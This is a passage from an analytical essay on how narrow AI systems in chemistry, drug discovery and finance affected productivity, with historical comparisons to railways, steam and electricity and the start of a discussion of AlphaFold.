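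Planning programs improved greatly in the 2010s through two different approaches. In one, Bartosz Grzybowski's group spent more than a decade writing tens of thousands of detailed rules for a program called Chematica. In 2018 the group and its partners reported that chemists had made all eight target molecules by following Chematica's plans. The German company Merck KGaA bought the program in 2017 and now sells it as Synthia.

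Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller instead trained neural networks on about 12 million published reactions. Their planner, described in *Nature* in 2018, works rather like AlphaGo. One network proposes promising reactions, another discards those unlikely to work, and a tree search explores the rest. It found routes to almost twice as many target molecules as an older search method, and was about 30 times faster. In a blind comparison, 45 chemists rated its routes and published ones about equally on average.

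Grzybowski now considers computers as good as human experts at planning complex syntheses. He helped build one of the leading programs, so his judgement isn't independent, but the blind comparison supports it, at least for simpler targets. Good free planners are also available, such as AiZynthFinder, which AstraZeneca released in 2020. Chemists still have to run the reactions, and a sensible route may yield very little product.

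### Model predictive control

Once a company makes a chemical in bulk, someone has to keep the plant running well. Temperatures, pressures and flows affect each other, often after a delay, and the most profitable settings are usually close to a limit that the plant must not cross. Since the 1970s, many plants have used model predictive control for this. The program contains a model of the plant, normally a set of weighted sums that engineers estimate by changing one input at a time and recording what happens. Every minute or so, it chooses the sequence of future adjustments that makes this sum as small as possible without crossing any limit:

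Σ(predicted output − target)² + λ × Σ(adjustment)²

The second part penalizes sharp changes, much like the term in genomic selection that penalizes large weights. The program then makes only the first adjustment, measures the result and repeats the calculation.

In a hypothetical example, a furnace is at 190°C and its target is 196°C. The model predicts that opening the fuel valve by one notch will raise the temperature by 2 degrees after one minute and by a total of 3 degrees after two. The program opens the valve by two notches and predicts 194°C after one minute and 196°C after two. After one minute, the thermometer reads 193°C, perhaps because the incoming oil is colder than usual. The program can correct for the error without identifying its cause. It lowers its forecast by one degree and opens the valve by another third of a notch.

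Qin and Badgwell (2003) explain in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that steadier temperatures are valuable mainly because they let a plant run closer to its limits. If a reactor must stay below 200°C and its temperature swings by 5 degrees, the operators have to aim for 195°C. If the program reduces the swings to 1 degree, they can aim for 199°C and may get more product from the same equipment. Engineers described some of the first applications in 1976, including one that brought in an extra $150,000 a year from a refinery column and another that saved a plastics plant $220,000 a year in energy.

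The companies that sold this software told Qin and Badgwell that they had completed more than 4,600 installations by the end of 1999, over twice the count of five years earlier. Refineries had 67% of the installations that the companies classified by industry. The largest installation, at a plant that made basic petrochemicals, monitored 603 measurements and adjusted 283 inputs, which involved too many effects for any team of operators to weigh every minute.

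The count is rough because each company used its own definition of an installation. A whole chemical plant counts as one, and so might an engine controller that a carmaker had copied thousands of times. The survey also left out systems that firms such as ExxonMobil and DuPont had installed themselves, so the true figure was probably higher.

Model predictive control took over the continual adjustments that operators used to make by hand or leave to simpler controllers. It didn't take over deciding what to produce, and people still start the plant, shut it down and deal with faults. Because rival refineries could buy the same software, much of the saving probably reached their customers. A refinery could stop using the software and run further from its operating limits, but it would use more fuel and lose some product. The software therefore improved the industry without disrupting it much.

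By 1999, companies were also using it in food processing, paper mills, aircraft and cars, although engineers had to build a new model for each process. More recent systems need less modelling by hand. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a program that learns by trial and error had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention.

### Predicting what a molecule will do

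A drug company can make and test only a tiny fraction of the molecules its chemists can imagine, so it tries to predict which ones deserve the effort. Models for this purpose are called quantitative structure-activity relationships, and the early ones were simple regressions. In the 1960s the American chemist Corwin Hansch popularised equations such as this one, to which I have been given invented numbers below:

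log(1/C) = 2.0 + 1.2 × log P − 0.3 × (log P)²

Here C is the drug concentration that produces a given effect, so a higher result means a stronger drug. P measures how much more readily the molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. A molecule that dissolves poorly in oil can't get through cell membranes, and one that dissolves poorly in water gets stuck in them, so the best value lies in between. With these numbers, the result peaks at 3.2, when log P is 2. At a log P of 0 or 4 it is 2.0, so the drug needs about 16 times the concentration to have the same effect.

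Later models replaced the single property with thousands of descriptors, such as how many times a nitrogen atom occurs four bonds away from an oxygen atom. *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, by Ma, Sheridan and colleagues at the American company Merck, explains that a drug company may maintain dozens of these models and update them every month, mainly to decide which compounds to test first. A model that explains only 30% of the variation in activity (an R² of 0.3) can still be quite useful for this.

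The reasoning behind the breeder's equation explains why a model with an R² of only 0.3 can still help chemists choose which compounds to test. That R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between predicted and true activity. If activity follows a bell curve and chemists test only the 1% of compounds with the highest predicted activity, those compounds will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more active than the collection's average.

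### Three tests of deep learning

In 2012 Merck ran a public contest to find out whether newer methods could better predict the results of tests on molecules. Contestants received data on 15 sets of between 2,000 and 50,000 molecules and had to predict results for molecules that Merck had tested later. This is harder than predicting results for a random sample, and closer to what chemists need, because the later molecules often differ from the earlier ones. George Dahl's team from the University of Toronto won, mostly with deep neural networks. *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* (2017) notes that the team had no trained computational chemist. The team's average R² was 0.49, compared with 0.42 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

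In ten years, Ma and colleagues had seldom seen any method beat random forests by so much. Some chemists thought the gain hardly justified such complicated models. By the same bell-curve reasoning, the improvement would increase the chosen compounds' margin over the average by about 8%. That is useful to a company that runs many projects, but no single project would depend on it.

In the US government's Tox21 challenge of 2014, contestants predicted molecules' results in 12 laboratory tests related to toxicity. The organisers supplied about 12,000 compounds for training and kept back 647 to score the entries. The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The winner, DeepTox, combined several methods but relied mainly on neural networks that predicted all 12 results together. Such networks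 share their middle layers between tests, so what they learn from some tests can improve their predictions for others that have little data.

The third system, AtomNet, also used the shape of the protein that a drug is meant to attach to. In *AtomNet*, Wallach, Dzamba and Heifets (2015), of the company Atomwise, placed the protein's binding site and a candidate molecule in a cube 20 ångströms (two millionths of a millimetre) wide and divided it into small cells. Filters slid through the cube in three dimensions, much as DeepBind's filters slide along DNA, to detect arrangements of atoms that help a molecule bind. The researchers compared AtomNet with Smina, a docking program that uses a formula to score how well a molecule fits.

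| Test | Measure | Newer system | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck contest | R² | 0.49 | 0.42 (random forest) |
| Tox21 | AUC | 0.846 | 0.829 (random forest) |
| AtomNet, presumed inactive molecules | AUC | 0.855 | 0.700 (docking) |
| AtomNet, measured inactive molecules | AUC | 0.745 | 0.607 (docking) |

AtomNet's lead looks the most impressive, but its best score comes from an easy test. The inactive molecules in that test were "decoys" that nobody had tried in a laboratory, chosen to look different from known drugs so that they would probably be inactive. When Wallach and colleagues used molecules that laboratories had found inactive, many of which closely resembled active ones, both programs did worse. In 2019 Lieyang Chen and colleagues trained similar networks on the decoys and found that they did about as well with the protein removed, so those networks had apparently learned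 to recognise decoys rather than binding.

A decade later, DeepTox is still hard to beat. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025) tested newer methods on the original 647 compounds. They went back to the original data because other researchers had altered it so much that published scores were no longer comparable. One widely used version counted missing results as evidence that a molecule was harmless. None of the seven other methods beat DeepTox's score of 0.846. A neural network from 2017 scored 0.844, and a large general-purpose language model with no special training scored 0.703.

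The comparison covers few recent methods, and one of the researchers had helped build DeepTox. But anyone can submit a better model to the public leaderboard, and the result makes it hard to argue that toxicity prediction has improved as fast as image recognition or language models.

### Fewer drugs for each dollar

*Deep Learning as an Opportunity*, a paper by some of DeepTox's creators, discussed the Merck contest and said it "remains to be shown" whether deep learning could affect drug discovery. They had reason to be careful, because earlier tools had improved enormously while the industry's results got worse. According to an essay by Scannell for the OECD, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, which amounts to halving every nine years. He named the trend "Eroom's law", after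 Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, proposed several causes:

- A new drug has to be better than the existing ones, many of which are good and have become cheap. The better the old drugs for high blood pressure are, the harder it is to improve on them.
- Regulators have demanded more evidence of safety over time, and they seldom relax a requirement.
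- Companies added staff and projects freely while profits were high.
- Companies came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, although scientists often didn't understand the disease well enough to know whether that protein mattered.

The last cause matters most for narrow AI, because prediction programs make it cheaper to search for molecules that block a chosen protein. If the company has chosen the wrong protein, even a molecule that blocks it perfectly will fail in trials, and the program will only have helped the company reach that failure sooner.

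Nobody knows how the industry would have done without its tools, and a count of approvals gives a cure and a slight improvement equal weight. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, finds that efficiency has stabilised recently, though a new drug now costs over $3.5 billion in research and development.

### When trials are the weak link

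Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $20 million to find each candidate and $80 million to test it, and that one in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1 billion. A program that made finding candidates free would cut that to $800 million, while one that instead doubled the success rate would cut it to $500 million. Companies spend the money for discovery years before they earn anything back, so free discovery would be worth somewhat more than this suggests, but still less than choosing better candidates.

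According to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell*, Scannell has since concentrated on how well laboratory tests and animal models predict what happens in patients, which is perhaps the main bottleneck in drug research. In 2016, he and Jim Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between the results of a test or animal model and patients' outcomes by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. A program that learns from a laboratory test that poorly predicts patients' outcomes can at best predict the results of that test.

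Better prediction of one step can help a great deal if it is the right step. Ebner and colleagues note that most late failures come from toxicity or from drugs that don't work. Tox21 measured effects on cells and proteins, which are only distantly related to harm in a patient. *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* describes a more relevant example, a network that predicted which drugs damage the liver, the most common safety reason for withdrawing a drug. It classified 87% of 198 drugs correctly. That is a small test, and nobody has a comparable dataset for predicting whether a new idea about a disease is right.

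### AI-designed drugs in patients

Companies that design drugs with AI have now run enough trials for a first comparison with other drugs. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly at the consultancy BCG, counted the trial results for molecules these companies had discovered. In phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

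This is what we would expect if the programs were good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but no better than people at understanding disease. Ten trials, however, are too few to be sure, since the true phase II success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The best-known candidate is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One set of programs picked the protein TNIK as a target, and another generated molecules to block it. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for development, which often takes several years.

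The phase IIa results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. In the trial, 71 patients in China received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (11 to 186 millilitres for the drug, and −116 to 76 for the placebo). The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The results are encouraging for a disease with few treatments, but only a larger and longer trial can establish that the drug works.

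Other candidates have done worse. Newspapers called Sumitomo's DSP-1181, which Exscientia helped design, the first AI-designed drug in human trials, but it went no further than phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in phase II in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of benefit faded.

The most advanced success, the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, relied more on physics than on machine learning. It came from a project that used Schrödinger's software to simulate how strongly molecules bind to a protein. Takeda, which owns the drug, reported in December 2025 that it had beaten a placebo in two large phase III trials. Biologists already had good evidence that the drug's target, TYK2, was involved in psoriasis, so the project could use the software for the task it suited, finding molecules that bind to that target. As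 of early 2026, no regulator appeared to have approved a drug designed mainly with AI.

### Effects on chemists, patients and other fields

In drug research, programs now make some of the decisions about which molecule to make next and how to make it. People still choose most of the diseases and targets, and drugs must still pass clinical trials before they reach patients. So far, the gains have gone to software firms, their investors, and chemists who spend less time on hopeless compounds. Patients will gain only if more of the drug candidates work. The large drug companies are mostly the same ones as before, and they could return to older methods by doing more laboratory work, so it is hard to call the change disruptive yet. That could change quickly if a few of the current candidates succeed, since the patents would belong to firms that barely existed in 2012.

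The models haven't transferred well to other problems either. In *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015), researchers from Stanford and Google trained networks on about 40 million measurements from more than 200 tests. What the networks learned carried over to only some new tests, and only with a great deal of data. A network that has trouble transferring from one protein to another is unlikely to be useful outside chemistry.

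Automated drug discovery may also affect people outside chemistry through what it helps to make. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues reported that they had taken a program that normally generated drug candidates and penalised predicted toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. Anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still have to make it, survive handling it and deliver it.

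## Whether the effects reached the whole economy

If narrow AI had changed American life before 2016 as much as electricity once did, output per hour should have grown faster across many industries. Finance should also have become noticeably cheaper, since lenders, card companies and traders had automated so many of their decisions. Even in the fairly calm years from 2012 to 2018, yearly growth in US output per hour varied between 0.3% and 1.4%, so nobody could have detected a technology that added only a tenth of a point. But one that added half a point a year for a decade would have left output per hour about 5% higher, which is much harder to miss.

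### What Americans pay for finance

In 2015 Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, published a long-run estimate of the cost of financial intermediation, the business of getting money from savers to borrowers:

unit cost = income of the finance industry / assets it handles for everyone else

The unit cost of finance is the industry's yearly income, which is its wages plus its profits, divided by the value of the assets it handles. Those assets are household loans, the debt and shares that companies issue, and deposits and similar safe holdings. If finance earns 8% of GDP and handles assets worth four times GDP, the unit cost is 2%, or 2 cents a year for each dollar of assets.

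In *Finance, Productivity, and Distribution* (2016), Philippon used newer data and again found that the unit cost had stayed at around 2% for 130 years. *The Evolution of Financial Services in the United States* (Greenwood, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025) reports that finance grew from 4.8% of US GDP in 1980 to 7.6% in 2006, then settled at about 7%. With assets at four times GDP, a fall in the unit cost from 2% to 1.5% would have saved customers 2% of GDP every year, which is large enough to have been visible.

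A constant unit cost is also weak evidence of greater efficiency, because we would expect it even if finance workers processed no more loans per hour than before. Suppose wages and the size of the typical loan both double over some decades. If clerks still spend the same number of hours on each loan, their pay per loan doubles too, and the cost per dollar lent stays the same.

One objection is that finance now serves more customers who are expensive to serve. A small loan to a poor household costs more per dollar lent than a large loan to a rich one, and the share of the poorest 40% of American households with some debt rose from 53% to 61% between 1989 and 2007. When Philippon adjusted for changes of this kind, the cost was lower but still did not fall significantly over time.

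The ratio also doesn't reflect any benefit from extra trading. If the cost of a trade halves and investors trade twice as often, the industry's income stays the same, though investors may be better off. Philippon, however, thought that technological improvements in finance had been concentrated in areas, such as trading, that were unlikely to matter much for people's welfare.

A more serious objection is that the unit cost measures what customers pay, which depends on competition as well as technology. In *Deregulation and Financial Intermediation Cost*, Bazot (2024) found that unit costs fell in most of the 15 countries studied, especially where they had been high in the 1970s. They stagnated in the United States and Britain, possibly because those countries had less left to deregulate and competition weakened. Banks in all these countries could buy similar software, so the American figures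 alone can't show that it saved nothing. But Bazot links the falls elsewhere to deregulation, so they are also weak evidence that the software reduced costs.

In *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (2019), Philippon reported that the US unit cost had begun to fall over the previous five years, and he credited technology and increased competition. But his charts ended in 2015 and showed no large drop by then.

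Finance did affect society through inequality. Philippon cites an estimate that finance professionals accounted for a quarter of the increase in the top 1%'s share of US income between 1979 and 2005. He attributes the rise in average pay in finance after 1980 partly to the automation of low-skill jobs, for instance by cash machines, and partly to the industry hiring more highly skilled people. Credit scores and trading programs probably don't explain most of finance's effect on inequality.

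He also notes that most of the growth in US credit since 1980 went to households, largely for property. Across countries, lending to firms predicts growth in income per person, but lending to households doesn't. Automated underwriting therefore expanded a kind of credit that seems to do little for growth, and some of the new lending probably just raised the price of land.

### Productivity before and after 2005

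Output per hour grew unusually fast in the United States from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, then slowed sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these average yearly rates for private business outside farming:

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1960–73 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 1973–81 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 1981–97 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
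| 2005–18 | 1.4% | 0.4% |

A society-wide effect is most likely to have occurred in the fast years, when automated underwriting, fraud detection and electronic trading all spread. But finance contributed little to the acceleration. Between 1997 and 2005, banks and other lenders added 0.03 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth and securities firms added 0.07, compared with 0.45 from makers of computers and electronics. Between 2005 and 2018, when trading programs and underwriting software were far more common, banks and other lenders subtracted 0.10 points a year from growth and securities firms subtracted 0.04.

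The financial crisis of 2008 explains some of that reversal, and bank output is hard to measure. Retail and wholesale trade are better evidence for an effect from narrow AI, since together they added 0.40 points a year in the fast period. Large retailers were using programs to forecast sales and decide how much stock to order, which would count as narrow AI under a broad definition. They were also installing scanners, building bigger stores and buying more from abroad, so the programs can account for only part of the gain. The contribution of both trades disappeared after 2005.

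Productivity growth in US manufacturing also slowed. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports that output per hour grew by 3.8% a year from 1987 to 2005 and by 0.4% a year from 2005 to 2023. Chemical plants and refineries kept using their control software throughout both periods.

In March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the business magazine Fortune (2016) reported that US productivity had grown by an average of just 0.5% a year since 2010. It cited two papers that estimated GDP would have been $3 trillion higher if the earlier boom had continued. The Bureau compared actual growth with the long-run average and estimated a total output loss of $10.9 trillion between 2005 and 2018, or $95,000 per worker.

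These figures make it hard to argue that narrow AI had raised productivity across the economy by 2016. It may still have had some effect, because growth might have been even slower without it. The Bureau also describes work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the most productive firms were still making strong gains but were hiring fewer people in response than such firms used to. A good program could have helped those firms a lot while barely affecting the national average.

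### Fogel's railways

The American economic historian Robert Fogel found a way around this problem. In a 1964 book, he asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. Historians had often treated them as indispensable because they carried so much freight. Fogel pointed out that without railways, people would have moved much of that freight by river, canal and wagon. What mattered was the extra cost, which he called the social saving:

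social saving = (cost of the same work by the next best method − actual cost) / national output

Shipping by boat was often cheaper per ton than shipping by train, so Fogel added the less obvious costs of water transport. Boats were slower and lost more cargo, and merchants had to store extra goods for the winter, when canals froze. For all freight, the social saving came to a little under 5% of national output. That was a large sum, but roughly equal to a year or two of economic growth. The saving would have been smaller if Americans without railroads had dug more canals.

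Fogel meant to overstate the saving, because he assumed that people would ship the same goods at the higher price, when in practice they would have given up shipments that were no longer worthwhile. His critics answered that railways also changed where people built factories and how large those factories grew. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg have since estimated that losing the railways would have cut US productivity in 1890 by about a quarter. In their account, workers and capital were already badly distributed across the country, and cheaper transport drew them to places where they were more productive.

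The gap between 5% and a quarter is a reason not to treat any estimate of social saving as precise. The method works best for technologies that do an existing job more cheaply without changing much else in the economy.

### The social saving from mortgage software

Automated mortgage underwriting is a suitable case because lenders had a working alternative and Fannie Mae asked them how much they saved. The calculation below applies Fannie Mae's figure of $1,300 saved per loan to 2002, when Americans were refinancing heavily, and to 2015, a more ordinary year. The loan counts are rounded assumptions, close to what lenders reported to the government.

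| | 2002 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| New mortgages | 15 million | 7.5 million |
| Share assessed by software | Two-thirds | All (a generous assumption) |
| Saving per loan | $1,300 | $1,700 (adjusted for inflation) |
| Total saving | $13 billion | $12.8 billion |
| GDP | $10.9 trillion | $18.2 trillion |
| Social saving | 0.12% of GDP | 0.07% of GDP |

Even in the better year, that is about one-fortieth of Fogel's figure for the railways. Spread over the seven years after Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae released their systems, it comes to less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year.

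The table leaves out some benefits. Software predicted default better than underwriters did, so a return to manual underwriting would mean more bad loans. If those loans added 0.2 percentage points a year to losses on the roughly $6 trillion that Americans owed on their homes in 2002, the cost would be $12 billion a year, nearly doubling the total. Part of that would be a transfer, though, because some of the money a lender loses on a defaulted loan is money that someone else has already spent. Faster loan processing adds very little. A household that refinances $150,000 at a rate one percentage point lower gains about $58 by finishing two weeks earlier, which comes to about $0.6 billion for 10 million households.

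Other considerations reduce the saving. Fannie Mae's figure may be too high. Without the software, lenders might also have had a clerk fill in something like Freddie Mac's one-page worksheet instead of relying on an underwriter's experience, much as Fogel's merchants would have used a canal as their next best method.

The same method gives similarly modest figures for card fraud and dairy farming. If card-fraud losses returned to their 1992 rate, they would rise by about 13 cents per $100 spent. On credit-card spending of around $3 trillion, that is $4 billion, or 0.02% of GDP. If ten years of genomic selection made each new dairy cow worth $1,000 more over her lifetime, the gain on the roughly 3 million cows that join the US herd each year would be $3 billion, or less than 0.02% of GDP.

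These estimates also explain how Philippon could find no improvement in an industry whose managers were sure they had saved money. If finance handles assets worth four times GDP, a saving of 0.12% of GDP lowers the unit cost by 0.03 percentage points, from 2% to 1.97%, which is too small a change to see on a chart covering 130 years.

Hulten's theorem would lead us to expect improvements to small tasks to have small effects on the whole economy, but the social saving doesn't depend in the same way on the theorem's assumption of an efficient economy. It requires only a reasonable guess about what people would have done without the technology. We can't make that guess for genome assembly, because people had no other way to do it.

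### Electric motors, steam and the J-curve

Powerful technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David responded in 1990 by pointing to the history of the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly through the 1920s, as firms replaced old buildings with ones designed for electric motors.

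Nicholas Crafts found an even longer delay for steam. He estimated that steam added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Its contribution peaked at around 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, by which time engineers had built more efficient high-pressure engines and put them in trains and ships.

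Crafts's early figure for steam is about the same as the yearly contribution of automated underwriting in the table above. An economist who dismissed steam in 1830 because its effect on growth was small would have been badly wrong, so a small figure in 2002 or 2016 isn't enough to settle the matter.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve as an explanation for such delays. A new technology requires firms to train staff, collect data and reorganise their work. These are investments, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. For example, a lender might have 100 staff who produce $10 million of services a year. If it moves ten of them to cleaning up old records and rewriting procedures for a new scoring program, its output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the cleaned-up records and new procedures are valuable.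 If all 100 return to ordinary work the next year and produce $11 million, measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the lender produces only 10% more than when it started.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official level once they counted the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. This large correction covers computing as a whole, and credit scoring accounts for only a very small part of it.

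The J-curve is a reasonable defence of deep learning, which had been in wide commercial use for only about four years when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It is a much weaker defence of the older systems. Refineries had used model predictive control for about forty years, roughly as long as factories took to adopt the electric motor, and card lenders had used credit scores for even longer. If these systems were going to transform the economy by themselves, the effects should have at least begun to appear by 2016.

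People also kept finding new uses for steam and electricity. Engineers first used steam to pump water out of mines and later to drive mills, locomotives and ships. Underwriting software, by contrast, has assessed borrowers for three decades, and its makers have mostly made it better at that one task. It already handled about two-thirds of US mortgages by 2002, so it had little room to grow.

Economists still disagree about whether the slowdown is temporary. Robert Gordon and John Fernald see slow growth as normal since the early 1970s and the boom of 1997–2005 as the exception, because computers have changed life less than electricity, engines and indoor plumbing did. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Syverson has replied that productivity also slowed between waves of innovation in the age of electricity. Whichever side is right about the future of AI, the assessment of what narrow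 systems had achieved by 2016 is the same.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

BLAST, the sequence search program, is free, so it adds almost nothing to GDP directly, however many biologists depend on it. Web search, a much bigger example, was using machine learning to rank pages before 2016 and is also free for most people. In surveys that Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year. Across 250 million adults, that would be more than $4 trillion, or over a fifth of GDP.

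The survey asked about losing search altogether, but without machine learning people would still have had search engines that ranked pages by simpler rules. Fogel's method would also count only the difference in value between search with machine learning and search without it. That difference is surely much smaller than the value of search as a whole, though nobody seems to have measured it. People also name very large sums when a question is hypothetical.

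Effects that GDP leaves out can be harmful, too. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. They reported being slightly happier and knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. The experiment tested the whole service, so it can't isolate the effect of the program that ranks posts.

Technology companies have argued that hidden benefits of this kind explain the productivity slowdown. Syverson found this explanation unconvincing in 2017. Productivity had slowed in many rich countries, and the size of the slowdown had little to do with how much each country used or produced digital technology. The missing output was also several times larger than most estimates of what people gained from free online services.

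Health is probably the most important thing GDP leaves out. Covid vaccines saved millions of lives, but GDP includes little more than what governments paid for them. Sequence analysis sped up the design of the first vaccines, but Chinese companies also made vaccines by the older method of growing the virus and killing it, and these were in use by the end of 2020. They were less effective against infection, and their makers also relied on genetic tests. Genomics can therefore be credited with only part of the lives saved, but even a small fraction would be worth more than all the money saved by mortgage software.

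### Does machine learning behave like a general-purpose technology?

The economists Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis tried to test whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology without waiting for growth figures. They used millions of online job advertisements to compare it with other emerging technologies, including blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing. A general-purpose technology should appear in advertisements from many industries, and in advertisements for research jobs outside the industry that created it, because firms elsewhere would be using it to invent things. Machine learning, together with related skills such as data science, was the most likely candidate.

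Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had reached a similar view by studying scientific papers. They found that research on learning systems grew rapidly after 2009, with much of the growth outside computer science, in fields that apply the methods.

Both studies are about what people intend to do with machine learning. A firm that advertises for a data scientist may never get anything useful from hiring one. Advertisements also use fashionable words, and employers may have renamed some statisticians' jobs. There is good evidence that machine learning spread widely in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence that it had produced benefits.

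Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson looked for gains from AI in a 2025 study of US factories, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Most of the AI they studied was narrow, such as systems for inspecting products or predicting when a machine would break down. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first, especially older ones, some of which had given up management practices that worked. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. The J-curve predicts this pattern, but the later gains were measured only among firms that survived, so adopters that failed would be missing from the comparison.

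More recent evidence, which increasingly concerns general-purpose language models, shows a similar gap between use and results. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service found some evidence that AI raises productivity on particular tasks, but judged that use at work was probably not yet widespread enough to raise productivity across the economy. Early in 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% said that their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Executives may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%. The systems also improved quickly during those years, so the survey describes an early stage.

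Even if machine learning does turn out to be a general-purpose technology, that won't make any single credit-scoring model one.

### Rating the industries

The lowest level on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale is practically irreversible change in one domain. Most of the systems do not reach that level, although several disrupted their industries.

| System | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lending: automated underwriting | Below the scale, but disruptive | Lenders could go back to manual review for somewhat over $1,000 a loan. |
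| Lending: card-fraud detection | Close to narrowly transformative | People can't check payments in time, but banks could probably cover higher losses through fees. |
| Trading: execution and market-making programs | Below the scale, but disruptive | Investors could tolerate slower trades and wider spreads, as they did for decades. |
| Genetics: genomic selection of cattle | Below the scale, but disruptive | Breeders could test bulls' daughters again and would keep most of the gains already made. |
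| Genetics: sequence search and assembly | Narrowly transformative | No number of people could do the work, and genomics would largely stop without it. |
| Chemistry: model predictive control | Below the scale, and barely disruptive | Plants would burn more fuel and lose some product, but the same firms would run them in much the same way. |
| Chemistry: drug-discovery programs | Below the scale, and not yet disruptive | Trials still decide which drugs reach patients, and chemists could test more molecules by hand. |

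The rating for fraud detection is the most debatable of these. If removing fraud detection led criminals to attack every online shop at once, losses might be far above the 1992 level, and online card payments might not survive. Fraud detection would then belong one level higher.

The middle level requires change in most important aspects of life, and there is no sign that sequence analysis raised productivity across the economy. Its use by doctors, police laboratories, plant breeders and public health agencies is an argument for a higher rating, but even its current rating depends on giving the software and the sequencing machines joint credit.

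The ratings would be higher if they covered all narrow systems together, because a country that lost them all might be unable to go back to the methods of 1970. Such dependence would be some evidence for the middle level, even though the rise in productivity that should accompany that level is missing after 2005.

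## AlphaFold and general-purpose models compared

In 2016, no single-task program had solved a famous scientific problem, and no general-purpose one had hundreds of millions of weekly users. Both now exist. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, while large language models such as ChatGPT write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. AlphaFold is about as good at its task as its supporters could have hoped, so comparing it with these models is a fairer test of what a program with one skill can do than a comparison using any earlier system.

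### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

AlphaFold takes in the chain together with similar chains from other species. These relatives contain clues about the shape. Suppose the 12th and 87th amino acids touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless the other gets smaller, so across many species the two tend to change together. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the program uses such patterns:

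1. It keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other.
2. It updates the pairs in groups of three, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart.
3. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and turns them into place.
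4. It feeds the result back in and refines it several times.

The output is the position of every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

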